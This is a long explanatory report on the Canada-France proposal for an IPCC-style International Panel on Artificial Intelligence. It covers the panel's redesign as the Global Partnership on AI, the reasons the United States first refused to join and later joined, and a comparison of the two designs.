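# The Canada-France proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, and how it became the Global Partnership on AI

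## What did Canada and France propose, and how closely did it follow the climate panel?

In 2018, Canada and France proposed the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI), an expert body to study artificial intelligence and its effects on societies and economies. *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020) reports that it was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The United States was the only G7 member that declined to join. The project became the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) in 2019, and 14 countries and the European Union launched it on 15 June 2020, with hubs in Paris and Montréal, according to Science|Business.

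Canada and France worked mainly through the G7, whose members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. The presidency rotates each year, and Canada held it in 2018 and France in 2019, so the two sponsors could set the agenda for two years in a row. The OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries, was already doing its own work on AI. It adopted a set of AI principles in May 2019 and later began hosting GPAI's secretariat.

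The IPCC is far larger than anything the two governments had in mind for the short term. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988. Any member state of the United Nations or the meteorological organisation may join, and 195 countries have. It produces scientific assessments, in which experts systematically judge what existing research shows, how certain it is and where experts disagree. It does no research of its own. The IPCC (2024) calls its assessments "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive". The experts may set out what different responses to climate change would achieve, but they do not tell a government which one to choose.

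### How the climate panel makes a report

An IPCC report starts with a scoping meeting, where nominated experts draft an outline. The Panel, made up of delegates from the member governments, then decides whether to go ahead with the report and sets its scope, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The Bureau, a group of scientific officers elected by the governments, selects from these nominees and may add people it knows from their publications, according to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*. Governments therefore set the scope and supply most of the candidates, but they do not pick the authors directly.

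The authors are hundreds of volunteer scientists who assess existing literature. They give priority to peer-reviewed work but may include government and industry reports if they vouch for their quality. Outside experts comment on the first draft. The second draft goes to experts and governments at the same time, with an early version of the Summary for Policymakers, the short text that most officials will read. The authors must answer every comment on both drafts in writing, and the IPCC publishes the comments and answers with the finished report. The Sixth Assessment Report received 206,478 comments, according to the IPCC's factsheet on review (2024).

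Government delegates and authors then meet in plenary session and go through the summary line by line until the governments agree on it. The authors check that changes in wording stay consistent with the underlying chapters. Governments only "accept" the chapters themselves, by which the IPCC (2024) means recognising them as comprehensive, objective and balanced without debating the text.

This last step is a bureaucratic burden, but Vidal, the French research minister closely involved in the AI proposal, thought it gave the IPCC its force. She addressed the panel on its thirtieth anniversary, on 13 March 2018, in *Ouverture de la 47ème assemblée plénière du GIEC* (Vidal, 2018). She argued that the panel's work puts politicians under an obligation, because governments cannot pretend to be unaware of a situation when they have themselves adopted the summary describing it. Less than three months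 later, she signed the joint statement calling for an equivalent body on AI.

### From a phrase in a speech to an organisation chart

The climate analogy came from President Emmanuel Macron. On 29 March 2018, while presenting a national AI strategy at the Collège de France in Paris, he suggested creating "un GIEC de l'intelligence artificielle", using the French acronym for the IPCC. *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Cassard, 2019) quotes his words. In translation, the purpose was to create independent world expertise that could measure and organise collective, democratic debate about scientific developments. Macron emphasised independence and public debate, and the quoted passage does not mention governments negotiating a common text.

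Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, published the first joint document, the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, on 7 June 2018, just before that year's G7 summit. In it, Vidal and the Canadian innovation minister, Navdeep Bains, called for an "international study group" with government experts at its core, joined by recognised experts from science, industry and civil society. The group "must be able to work independently" and would analyse "scientific, technical and socioeconomic information" about AI and the consequences of its use. The IPCC uses the same three adjectives for its own assessments. This wording is the statement's closest resemblance to the climate panel, which the ministers did not mention. They also wanted a small permanent structure and a task force that would report by the end of the year on scope, governance and implementation.

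Macron returned to the comparison on 12 November 2018 at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting held that year at UNESCO in Paris. Macron (2018), in *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*, promised to use France's G7 presidency to create "an equivalent of the renowned IPCC for artificial intelligence". The idea had grown by then, and he said the new body should have a large scope and work with civil society, leading scientists and "all the innovators here today". He wanted the OECD to support it on innovation and UNESCO to support it on ethics, and added that no genuine IPCC for AI was possible without ethical reflection. This ethical role differed from the IPCC's, which assesses social and economic research as well as physics but was not set up to supply the ethics of climate change.

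Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced the mandate with Bains and Mounir Mahjoubi, France's secretary of state for digital affairs, at a G7 conference on AI in Montreal on 6 December 2018. In the text on the prime minister's website, the study group had become the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Its mission was to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI" in a way that combined respect for human rights, diversity and inclusion with the pursuit of innovation and growth. It would produce reports and assessments "at the request of its members", set up working groups, follow the AI work of the G7, the G20, the OECD and the United Nations, and look for gaps.

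The two governments wanted the panel to view AI from six perspectives: progress in science and technology, changes in the economy, human rights, effects on society as a whole, "geopolitical developments" and the diversity of cultures.

Canada and France also listed eight example themes: data collection and access; data control and privacy; trust in AI; acceptance and adoption; the future of work; governance, laws and justice; responsible AI and human rights; and equity, responsibility and public good. *Wired* reported that the panel would also discuss military uses of AI. The list has no military theme, although "geopolitical developments" is broad enough to cover them. It also has no separate theme for accidents, misuse or loss of control over advanced systems.

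On 16 May 2019, after a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris, Bains and Cédric O, Mahjoubi's successor, published the fullest account of the plan: a draft declaration and a one-page organisational sheet, both for discussion. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) lists Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, New Zealand and the European Union as having expressed interest. Apart from Canada and France, the United States was the only G7 country not listed. The ministers planned a formal launch at the G7 summit in Biarritz later that year.

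The sheet, the Government of Canada's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), shows five parts:

- An annual high-level meeting would give strategic direction.
- A steering committee, with members from states, industry, the scientific community and civil society, would meet two or three times a year and oversee the panel together with the participating countries.
- A "Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary" would carry out the work plan and meet once a year to produce a report. (Multistakeholder means that companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside governments.)
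- Working groups would each take one field, with governance, innovation and development as the examples.
- A secretariat would handle administration and relations with other international bodies.

Participating countries would "commit to consider and advance the observations and conclusions of IPAI". The eight themes from December were reduced to six by merging the two on data and dropping "equity, responsibility and public good". The panel would also "showcase key achievements in AI", which is closer to promotion than to assessment.

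Ottawa and Paris published slightly different versions of the sheet. Canada's version has an "independent Secretariat" in both the text and the chart. The French version, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, from the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, the Direction générale des Entreprises (DGE), has only a "Secretariat". The press releases also differ, with Cédric O calling for an international "platform" in the Canadian one and international "expertise" in the DGE's. These differences may not reflect a disagreement, since both sheets were drafts and the changes could come from translation or successive rounds of editing. The word "independent" also mattered less than it seems to, because the secretariat was to run the office and the experts were to write the reports.

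### How far the likeness went

The IPCC and IPAI designs are fairly similar in who decides what the reports cover. IPCC governments agree on the scope of each report, and IPAI was to report at its members' request, under a high-level meeting that set the direction. The Canadian and French drafts leave open whether one country could commission a report or whether all had to agree. This matters because the panel's members would include rivals in the AI industry.

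The proposal was less like the IPCC in how reports would be written. In the IPCC, scientists write the reports, while government delegates commission, comment on and approve them. The June 2018 statement instead put government experts inside the group that would do the analysis, and the May 2019 plan gave the yearly report to a plenary of mixed membership. Neither text explains how the experts would be chosen. The drafts also lack outside review, rules on which literature counts, and a fixed vocabulary for expressing certainty. The Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, the draft that participants were to endorse, refers to separate terms of reference, which may have been meant to cover some of this. Still, the published papers describe who would sit on the panel in much more detail than how it would reach a finding.

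The plan departs furthest from the IPCC in how reports are approved. The sheet has IPAI "adopt" reports, but it does not identify which body would do so, and it includes no equivalent of the IPCC's line-by-line approval session. Instead, governments would have promised to consider and advance the panel's conclusions before any were written. This was a loose commitment, whereas IPCC governments bind themselves to a particular text after arguing over it. By Vidal's account, the plan left out what makes the IPCC matter. However, a panel that does not need every government's consent can publish findings that some of them dislike, and Macron had asked for independence in the first place.

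IPAI's steering committee would have included industry representatives, giving them a share in overseeing the whole body. In the IPCC, only governments sit on the Panel and elect its Bureau, so companies can contribute only through the literature, the review or nominated experts. There was a clear reason to include private firms, since they largely build AI, but they could also have helped to steer judgements about their own products. In August 2019 a *Nature* editorial, *International AI ethics panel must be independent*, backed the Franco-Canadian panel and urged its founders to shield it from undue influence.

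Membership of the IPCC does not depend on a country's political system. To join IPAI, a government would have had to commit itself to ten shared values, "including in their development, use and adoption of AI". Several are uncontroversial, such as scientific collaboration and closing digital divides, but the eighth is a commitment to promote and protect democratic institutions, the rule of law, the free market, human rights and the freedom of the press. The drafts do not name any country that this would exclude, but China is the obvious case. In his November 2018 speech, Macron had contrasted a "Californian form of Internet", driven by private companies, with a "Chinese-style Internet" under state control, and had argued for a third path that democratic governments would help to regulate. It is unclear from the founding papers whether the two sponsors meant to exclude China or merely accepted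 that their wording would do so. Either way, a panel of like-minded democracies would have lacked part of the IPCC's authority, which comes from oil exporters and low-lying islands agreeing to the same summary.

The last difference is that the IPCC, as a matter of principle, informs policy but does not advise on it. IPAI was to conduct analysis "in order to guide AI policy development", share best practices and support the adoption of the technology it was studying. *Nature*'s editors understood it to be a committee that would advise on ethics. These are legitimate jobs for an international body, but they are hard to combine with assessment, because readers who know that a panel exists to encourage responsible adoption will wonder how freely it could report that some kind of AI should not be adopted.

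The drafts describe a policy forum with an expert report attached, which borrowed the climate panel's prestige and member-led agenda but little of its procedure. The name partly reflects this difference, since its "I" stood for "International" and the IPCC's stands for "Intergovernmental". French officials probably used the comparison to express an ambition rather than to specify rules, since it outlasted the project's original name. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle* (2019) records that on 26 September 2019, after the name had changed, France's AI coordinator still called the project a "GIEC de l'intelligence artificielle" ("IPCC of artificial intelligence") before a parliamentary committee and described its aim as independent world expertise.

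### Would a closer copy have worked?

Two weeks after the Montreal announcement, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the think tank The Future Society, argued for following the IPCC. In *AI & Global Governance*, Miailhe (2018) wrote that AI resembles climate change in its complexity and uncertainty, and that governments that compete fiercely could still use a common base of facts to measure progress against. But Miailhe wanted some changes to the IPCC model. Critics had faulted the IPCC for imprecise statements of certainty and for value judgements hidden inside them, and an AI panel would inherit both problems. It would also need to be stricter about literature that had not been peer reviewed, which in AI ranges from reports by national academies to scaremongering.

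The main objection to copying the IPCC is that it is slow. Vidal counted five assessment reports in the panel's first thirty years, or one every six years. An AI panel on that schedule that reported in 2018 would not have reported again until 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT changed the field. The delay comes mainly from the long gap between reports and from the successive rounds of drafting, comment and negotiation that make the result authoritative. Outdated literature is at most a minor cause, since the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report included papers that journals had accepted as late as one to three months before the final draft.

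The objection also concerns who holds the evidence. Climate scientists publish most of what an assessment needs. In AI, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out, emphasizing peer-reviewed research excludes the most current information, which leading developers keep private. Later experience has supported the worry about pace. In its preliminary report of 2026, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI described an "evidence dilemma" in which the technology has often moved on by the time policymakers have enough evidence to act (The Next Web, 2026). Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Le Poidevin, said AI's capabilities were ahead of both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt.

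Defenders of the model have two replies. Carnegie argues that no single effort can be inclusive, fast and rigorous at once, so several should run side by side. The United Nations would produce the periodic reports in which governments are deeply involved, because that involvement gives scientific conclusions political legitimacy. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) would keep the model but speed up its procedure. It proposed an annual report built on working groups' half-yearly updates, with an advisory council that could amend or approve the text by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. Dissenters could record their views in footnotes. This would stop a single government from holding up a report, but governments that had voted against the summary could more easily disown it.

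Neither reply addresses what companies keep private. The IPCC's rules already allow authors to use industry reports, so peer review is less of a barrier than claimed in the objection, but authors can only assess what a company chooses to release. IPAI's design partly met both complaints, with an annual report and companies on the steering committee, but it didn't require those companies to disclose anything.

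## Why did the United States refuse to join, and why did it change its mind?

American reluctance is visible in the *Chair's Summary* of the G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris on 15 May 2019, where the United States is missing from the list of interested governments. Canada and France published the same list the next day. The summary records no American objection, and absence from the list did not necessarily mean opposition. Australia and Chile, which attended as guests, are also missing, yet Australia became a founding member of GPAI a year later.

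The US position was clear by the end of 2019. Cédric O went to Washington that December and raised the project with Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer. O later told WIRED that there was "a common consensus but for one country". On 6 January 2020, Simonite called the United States "the lone holdout". The other six G7 members were already meeting every two weeks with several more interested countries, and hoped to launch in "early 2020".

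The United States did take part in other international work on AI. A week after the Paris meeting, it joined 41 other countries in approving the OECD's AI principles. *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* (Alexander, 2019), written on behalf of the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explained the choice of venue. It called the OECD unique because its members shared democratic values and a commitment to innovation, and said the United States could keep promoting "a pro-innovation agenda" there. In August 2019, the United States also accepted the G7's Biarritz strategy on digital policy, which committed leaders to explore ways to share multidisciplinary research results on AI (quoted in Byrd, 2020, *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report*). That wording was very close to IPAI's draft declaration, so the United States had accepted a good part of the panel's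 purpose while still refusing to join it.

### The American objections

Lynne Parker, Kratsios's deputy, told WIRED that the United States had refused to join because the group "could be too heavy-handed". She said it was unethical to "squash down" AI to the point where nobody wanted to use it. She also thought the group would duplicate work already under way at the OECD. The White House also complained that the group was unnecessary bureaucracy.

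Little in the founding papers suggests heavy regulation. Neither IPAI nor its successor could have issued binding rules or regulated a company. The Government of Canada's draft declaration says that its shared values may be in tension and lets participants set their own priorities "as appropriate". It also calls for a review of the arrangement within three years of the launch.

Joining would still have been a real political burden for an administration that wanted to keep regulation light, though a much smaller one than Parker described. Participating governments were to "commit to consider and advance" the panel's conclusions. Considering a report is easy, but advancing it means acting on it or at least arguing for it. A government that disliked a finding on privacy, for example, would have had to explain why it was ignoring a body it had promised to support.

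Cédric O's reply may have made matters worse. He said he sympathised with the worry about slowing American companies, but pointed to China's use of facial recognition to strengthen its security apparatus. He argued that Western countries that did not want this model needed "some rules that must be common". The argument was likely to appeal to Washington, which had already imposed sanctions on Chinese AI companies. But it also confirmed Parker's fear, because a sponsor of the project was presenting it as a route to common rules.

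Kay Mathiesen, a philosopher at Northeastern University who works on information ethics, thought the American position "pretty simplistic". In the university's *The G7 wants to regulate artificial intelligence*, she argued that the G7 would not gain the power to impose regulations on American industry, so joint research and recommendations could not put the country behind. She thought doing nothing would be more damaging, because products that invaded people's privacy could provoke a consumer backlash and slow AI down. She also wanted the United States to take part from the start, so that it could argue for its own balance between privacy, security and innovation.

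In May 2020 Mathiesen made a different point in the Associated Press' *US Joins International AI Panel*. She said that American technology companies operate everywhere, so they might have had to follow regulations developed by the rest of the G7 even if the United States stayed out. If the group's advice could become law in Europe or Japan, it was not as harmless as she had suggested in January. But her new point is also a better argument for joining, because by staying out the United States would have given up its say in that advice without protecting American companies from the resulting laws.

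The complaint about bureaucracy had some basis. The organisational sheet had five parts, for a body with no powers that would produce one report a year. But the sums were small. Byrd records that Canada and Quebec together promised C$15 million over five years for an expert centre in Montreal. The United States also later agreed to join a body with several layers of committees, which suggests that their number was not the real obstacle. *G7 science ministers pledge to launch 'Global AI Partnership'*, a news report from the end of May 2020, describes a steering committee, a plenary of experts and a council that included ministers, all above the working groups.

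Duplication was the strongest of the three complaints. The OECD already had a network of AI experts advising its members on policy, and Parker was content with the OECD's principles because they were not too restrictive. Those principles cover inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, safety and security, and accountability. IPAI's ten shared values overlap with much of that list, and Canada and France published them only days before ministers adopted the OECD text. A government that had just agreed to the OECD principles could reasonably question the need for a second set.

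The argument is much weaker when applied to the panel's reports. Principles set out what governments should aim for, whereas a scientific assessment is meant to answer questions such as what AI systems can do, how quickly they are improving and how they are affecting employment. The sponsors had also anticipated the complaint, and the mandate from the Prime Minister of Canada already called for IPAI to draw on the OECD's work. By January 2020, France and Canada were telling WIRED that the OECD would partly support the new body, which they had designed to complement the OECD's other AI programmes.

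Bloomberg's *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China* (2020) describes the objection slightly differently, reporting that Washington had worried the group would conflict with the OECD's framework. Conflict would be worse than wasteful duplication, because the group could produce a second, stricter set of norms to compete with one that the United States liked. This concern fits better with Parker's fear of a heavy-handed approach, and it was probably the more serious one.

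### The reversal of May 2020

Kratsios announced the change in a *Wall Street Journal* article on 27 May 2020, which the White House excerpted in *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020). He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was reportedly using AI to find and punish critics of its pandemic response, and to assign people colour codes that determined who could go out and who had to quarantine. He said that countries faced "a stark choice" about which vision of AI would prevail, and that this was why the G7's technology ministers would agree the next day to launch GPAI with other democracies.

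In his interview with Bloomberg, Kratsios acknowledged that the Trump administration had generally been sceptical of multilateral agreements, but said this one mattered as a check on China's approach to AI. He compared it to the American campaign against Chinese suppliers of 5G, the mobile networks that countries were then starting to build. In 2019 the United States and 31 other countries had met in Prague and agreed on cybersecurity standards. These included warnings about suppliers from countries outside international norms on security and data protection, which many took to mean the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Both companies denied that they would create back doors for Beijing. Kratsios said the 5G and AI initiatives both aimed to set limits on Chinese companies seeking to expand abroad.

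The comparison with 5G is weak. A government can act on a warning about 5G by buying its equipment from someone else, but GPAI was not going to advise anyone on suppliers or draw up technical standards. In an interview with the Associated Press on 28 May, Kratsios complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards on facial recognition and surveillance at the United Nations, but he also said the United States had worked hard to make clear that GPAI would not be "a standard-setting or policy-making body". GPAI could therefore do little directly about Chinese standards. At most, it could help democracies agree on a common position to take elsewhere.

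The ministers met by video that day, in a meeting chaired by Kratsios and Kelvin Droegemeier, the president's science adviser. Most of their declaration was about COVID-19. According to Inside Global Tech's *White House Hosts G7 Science and Technology Ministerial on COVID-19* (2020), the declaration included support for GPAI and pledges to share research data, use high-performance computing against the virus and extend broadband.

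### China, the OECD or the presidency?

The most direct evidence is for rivalry with China, which Kratsios gave as his reason in the article and in both interviews. At least one Canadian supporter of the project believed him. Rémi Quirion, chief scientist of Quebec, which was to host one of GPAI's centres, said in *G7 science ministers pledge to launch ‘Global AI Partnership’* that the American decision was a little surprising given earlier discussions. He attributed it to the speed of AI development in China, which had convinced Washington "that it was better to partner than play on its own".

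But the rivalry with China already existed when the United States refused to join. The Prague meeting, the sanctions on Chinese AI companies and Cédric O's warning about a Chinese model all came before or alongside Parker's objections, and none of them had persuaded the United States to join. Kratsios told Bloomberg that the pandemic had since made fears about China more urgent. Relations were also worsening quickly. On 27 May, Secretary of State Michael Pompeo declared that the United States could no longer certify Hong Kong as politically autonomous. These developments may have changed the administration's mind. They also made China the easiest reason for a sceptical administration to give in public, so Kratsios's emphasis on China does not prove that it mattered most.

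The evidence for the OECD's role is more mixed. Kratsios told the Associated Press that the United States joined because of a year of negotiations and changes to the group's scope. Bloomberg reported that the new group would also ask its members to follow the OECD's principles, which dealt with the fear of a conflict between the two. However, Kratsios did not single out the OECD's provision of the secretariat, so treating it as the decisive concession is an inference. The timing does not support that inference, because some OECD support was already part of the plan in January 2020, when Parker was still objecting. Sarah Box, a counsellor at the OECD, said only that countries had "needed to reach a certain comfort level with the concept".

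It is also unclear how much the United States gained. The drafts had IPAI "guide" policy, but never gave it the power to make policy or set standards. Kratsios spoke of making GPAI's limits clear, so the Americans may have obtained an explicit assurance that it would not do something the sponsors had never intended. That could still have mattered a lot to them, given how O had talked about common rules.

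The G7 presidency is the least certain of the three explanations. The United States took it over in January 2020, and Kratsios's article called that year's meetings under American leadership "a critical opportunity" to shape AI. But in these accounts, neither he nor any other American official gives the presidency as the reason for joining. The explanation is still plausible, because without a change of course the United States would have chaired the G7 while the other six members launched a project that had come out of it. By joining, it could host the announcement, make COVID-19 one of the partnership's first subjects and present the partnership as a democratic answer to China. However, it could instead have used the chair to keep the project off the agenda, and Parker's comments appeared after the American presidency had begun.

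Most likely, the assurances about GPAI's role removed the main American objection, and concern about China then gave the administration a reason to join that it could defend at home. The G7 presidency probably affected the timing and presentation of the decision more than the decision itself.

### A change of principle?

Kratsios returned to the White House in Donald Trump's second term as director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. At a United Nations Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, he rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI, as quoted in Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*. He also described fixations on social equity, "climate catastrophism" and existential risk as dangers to progress, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*. In the same debate,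 France's delegate cited GPAI as evidence of his country's commitment to using AI for peace and the common good.

Five months later, on 20 February 2026, Kratsios repeated at an international AI summit in New Delhi that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) also warns against subjecting the technology to "bureaucracies and centralized control", and names climate among the "risk-focused obsessions" that become excuses for centralisation. These views were strongly at odds with a body that its sponsors had advertised as an IPCC for AI.

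The complaints about bureaucracy and excessive caution repeat those the White House made in January 2020. Speeches from 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence of what Kratsios believed five years earlier, but his remark to the Associated Press dates from the day the United States joined and supports the same conclusion. He accepted GPAI on the understanding that it would not set standards or make policy, so this looks like a change of mind about one organisation that left the principle behind the earlier objections unchanged.

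Kratsios's tone later hardened. In 2020 he praised GPAI as the first global organisation of its kind, but in New Delhi he told governments that putting their own people first did not mean joining "purely symbolic" efforts. That description could easily apply to a partnership without authority over standards or policy.

In practice, the United States has been more open to cooperation than its speeches suggest. It signed the New Delhi summit's declaration, after declining to join the Paris summit's statement the year before. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes the declaration's references to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks, and suggests that Washington may be open to cooperation on those terms. China signed too. Kratsios had justified joining GPAI in 2020 as a way for democracies to counter China, so Washington's decision to sign alongside China suggests that it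 cared more about avoiding obligations than about who else signed. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) reports that leaders at the June 2026 G7 summit in Evian pledged closer coordination on the most advanced AI and discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models. Such a scheme would let the United States grant or withhold access, a form of control that IPAI's drafts had never offered it.

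## What changed when the panel became the Global Partnership on AI?

The panel had a new name and most of its new structure well before the United States agreed to join in May 2020. A year earlier, the Government of Canada had announced that IPAI would formally launch at the Biarritz summit in August 2019.

The G7 leaders who met in Biarritz on 26 August did not launch the project. Their *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019) mentions it in part of one sentence, under its new name. The leaders "acknowledge" the Global Partnership on AI, proposed by Canada and France, along with "other related initiatives". In the next sentence they "welcome" the OECD's willingness to support their work on AI, which is warmer language, since acknowledging a project only recognizes that it exists.

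The leaders borrowed IPAI's language on sharing research results but left out the Government of Canada's ambition to make the panel a "global point of reference". The Biarritz summit was supposed to launch the panel, but the OECD (2020) later described it only as the place where France and Canada officially proposed GPAI.

### Who chose the new name?

The project's name changed between 16 May and 26 August 2019. There appears to be no first-hand account of who changed it or why. The French government's May press release, *Le Canada et la France œuvrent aux côtés de la communauté internationale* (2019), still called the body a "groupe international d'experts", or G2IA.

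According to the Assemblée nationale's record, Bertrand Pailhès, France's AI coordinator, used the new name at his parliamentary hearing a month after the summit but gave no reason for it. He said that Biarritz had produced an agreement to create the body, with the support of G7 members and "between Canada and the OECD", which is a stronger claim than the leaders' text supports. He abbreviated the body's name as GPAI on one slide and G2IA on another.

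The new name dropped "experts" from the French title and "panel" from the English one. A partnership sounds less like a body that issues findings, which would have suited Washington. It would also have suited the OECD, which had its own network of AI experts. The leaders welcomed the OECD's support in the same paragraph that introduced the new name. Washington or the OECD could have asked for the change, or the sponsors could have made it themselves to attract more members.

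### From Paris to the launch

The next step was the Global Forum on AI for Humanity, held in Paris from 28 to 30 October 2019. Malik Ghallab, a robotics researcher and co-organiser, counted nearly 450 participants from 24 countries, most of them academics. In CNRS Le Journal's *Un forum mondial pour une intelligence artificielle responsable*, he called the forum a launch pad for GPAI, whose working groups would take the forum's recommendations as their first agenda. The topics included data, the future of work and the delegation of decisions to machines, according to the newsletter of France's AI research programme, PNRIA (2019). GPAI set up working groups on data and on work, but not on delegating decisions to machines.

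Ghallab also said the IPCC had inspired GPAI but that the partnership should work differently. He expected a permanent secretariat, a council of governments, a steering committee, working groups and annual plenary meetings. He listed nothing equivalent to the IPCC's assessment reports.

President Macron addressed the forum on 30 October. According to the official timeline in FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, he announced a secretariat at the OECD and two centres of expertise, one in Montreal and one in Paris under Inria, the French national computer science institute. Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (2019) quotes him saying that GPAI's goal was "to foster debate and hopefully reach a consensus on key issues".

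By mid-November the blueprint had a ruling council that included ministers and the four working groups GPAI eventually started with. This limits how much of the redesign the American negotiations can explain. Kratsios spoke of a year of talks, so Washington may have influenced the blueprint before joining, but accounts differ on who was negotiating that autumn. Ghallab told CNRS Le Journal that representatives of the G7 countries were working out the details with other partners, whereas Science|Business described talks mainly between French and Canadian officials. Koichi Akaishi, Japan's vice-minister for innovation policy, said his government was not yet taking part because the idea was "not so clear". Japan had expressed interest in May, so at least one likely member was less certain of what it would be joining after six months of redesign.

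On 28 May 2020, the G7's science and technology ministers agreed to launch the partnership. Their declaration (G7, 2020) gave it an initial focus that included responding to and recovering from COVID-19. GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) announced the partnership on 15 June. Besides the G7 countries and the European Union, the founders were Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea. According to two footnotes in the statement, they announced it before the EU had finished joining and before the OECD secretariat formally existed.

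### The partnership as founded

The founders wanted GPAI to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI" by supporting research and applied activities. GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) gives the clearest early description of how the parts fitted together:

- A council of ministers or deputy ministers set the strategic direction and had the final say, including on membership.
- A steering committee of five government and six non-government representatives drew up work plans and established working groups.
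- The Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary, a community of 100 to 150 experts, met at least once a year.
- Four working groups, with members from the plenary, covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. A subgroup on the pandemic sat within the one on responsible AI.

The OECD secretariat supported the council and the steering committee, while the two centres supported the experts. The Montreal centre supported the plenary and the groups on responsible AI and data governance, and the Paris centre supported the other two groups.

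The experts took part as individuals and did not represent their countries or employers. GPAI asked them for six to eight hours a month, or about two working weeks a year, and they had to find their own travel funding. That is very little time for original research, so the groups needed outside help. In *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on data governance* (2020), the data group invited partners to bid for a study of how AI developers use data, the resulting benefits and harms, and the problems that arise when data is or is not available. Bidders had until 6 September 2020, less than three months after the launch.

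The experts started work before the governing bodies were complete. The data group's report is dated November 2020. At the summit the following month, Macron thanked Italy, Japan and the United States, which had just been elected to the steering committee. They would sit on it with France, Canada and six non-government experts.

### The two designs compared

The table compares the IPAI drafts with GPAI's founding statement and its later rules. Those rules include GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), an imperfect guide to the partnership of 2020 because the council revised them in Tokyo in November 2022. The 2021 description predates that revision and matches the revised terms on most items in the table.

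| | IPAI (drafts of 2018 and 2019) | GPAI (2020 to 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Analysis to guide AI policy and responsible adoption | Research and applied projects to guide responsible development and use |
| Main output | Reports and assessments at members' request, and a yearly report | Project results, and a yearly report drawing on them |
| Who sets the agenda | Members, with direction from a high-level meeting | The council and steering committee, with input from the experts |
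| What members commit to | Ten shared values, and to "consider and advance" the panel's conclusions | Shared values, with no promise about conclusions |
| Secretariat | Administrative; "independent" in Canada's version | At the OECD, with separate centres for the experts |
| Values text | Its own list of ten | The OECD's AI principles |
| Membership | Countries that accept the ten values | Countries that endorse the OECD values and win a two-thirds vote of the council |

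The clearest loss is the promise to "consider and advance" the panel's conclusions. That wording does not appear in the founding statement, the 2021 description or the 2022 terms. Under the 2022 terms, ministers "welcome" and discuss the experts' work, and may issue recommendations based on it when they think it appropriate. A government could therefore ignore a finding without breaking a promise.

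Governments could also say that a finding was not GPAI's. A disclaimer at the front of GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2020) describes its contents as the experts' personal opinions, which do not necessarily reflect the views of GPAI, the OECD or their members. The 2022 terms require disclaimers on every output. This is almost the opposite of the IPCC's process, in which governments approve text line by line.

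This gave the experts some freedom. By 2022, governments could comment on drafts, but only the experts leading a project had to approve the result. In this respect, GPAI arguably provided the independent expertise Macron had asked for in 2018. But it also meant that no minister had to endorse what the experts wrote.

IPAI never had a regular cycle of scientific assessments like the IPCC's, so GPAI did not abolish one. GPAI kept IPAI's yearly report, but as a synthesis of its own working groups' output. Under the 2022 terms, the report was also to include an assessment of "key AI developments and trends". The terms do not provide for the assessments at members' request that the Prime Minister of Canada had announced, so a government that wanted to know, for example, how AI was affecting employment had to get the question accepted as a theme or a project.

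GPAI's documents follow the IPCC's language more closely than IPAI's mandate did. In 2021, GPAI claimed to assess the "scientific, technical, and socio-economic information" relevant to AI's impacts on a comprehensive, objective, open and transparent basis, and to consider "options for adaptation and mitigation". Adaptation and mitigation are terms from climate policy, and the whole sentence, which GPAI kept when it revised its terms in 2022, follows the IPCC's statement of its own role almost word for word. But GPAI did not adopt the procedures that give such a statement its meaning. The 2022 terms only permit working groups to assess existing research, and they include no outside peer review, no rules on literature and no common scale of certainty. IPAI's published drafts already had these gaps, and GPAI did not fill them.

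Governments gained more control over the agenda. In the Government of Canada's sheet, the steering committee shared oversight of the panel with the participating countries, whereas GPAI's steering committee carried out the council's directions. Non-government members outnumbered officials on GPAI's committee by six to five in 2021, which gave them influence over the work plan but no final authority. Governments also nominated many of the experts. GPAI first admitted self-nominated experts in 2021, when it took 15.

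Replacing IPAI's ten values with the OECD's principles brought both losses and gains. IPAI's list included the free market, freedom of the press and space for civil society, none of which appears in the OECD text annexed to the 2022 terms. But the OECD text includes internationally recognised labour rights, and it is stronger on safety. It has a full principle on robustness, security and safety, while IPAI's values mentioned digital security but not the safety of AI systems themselves.

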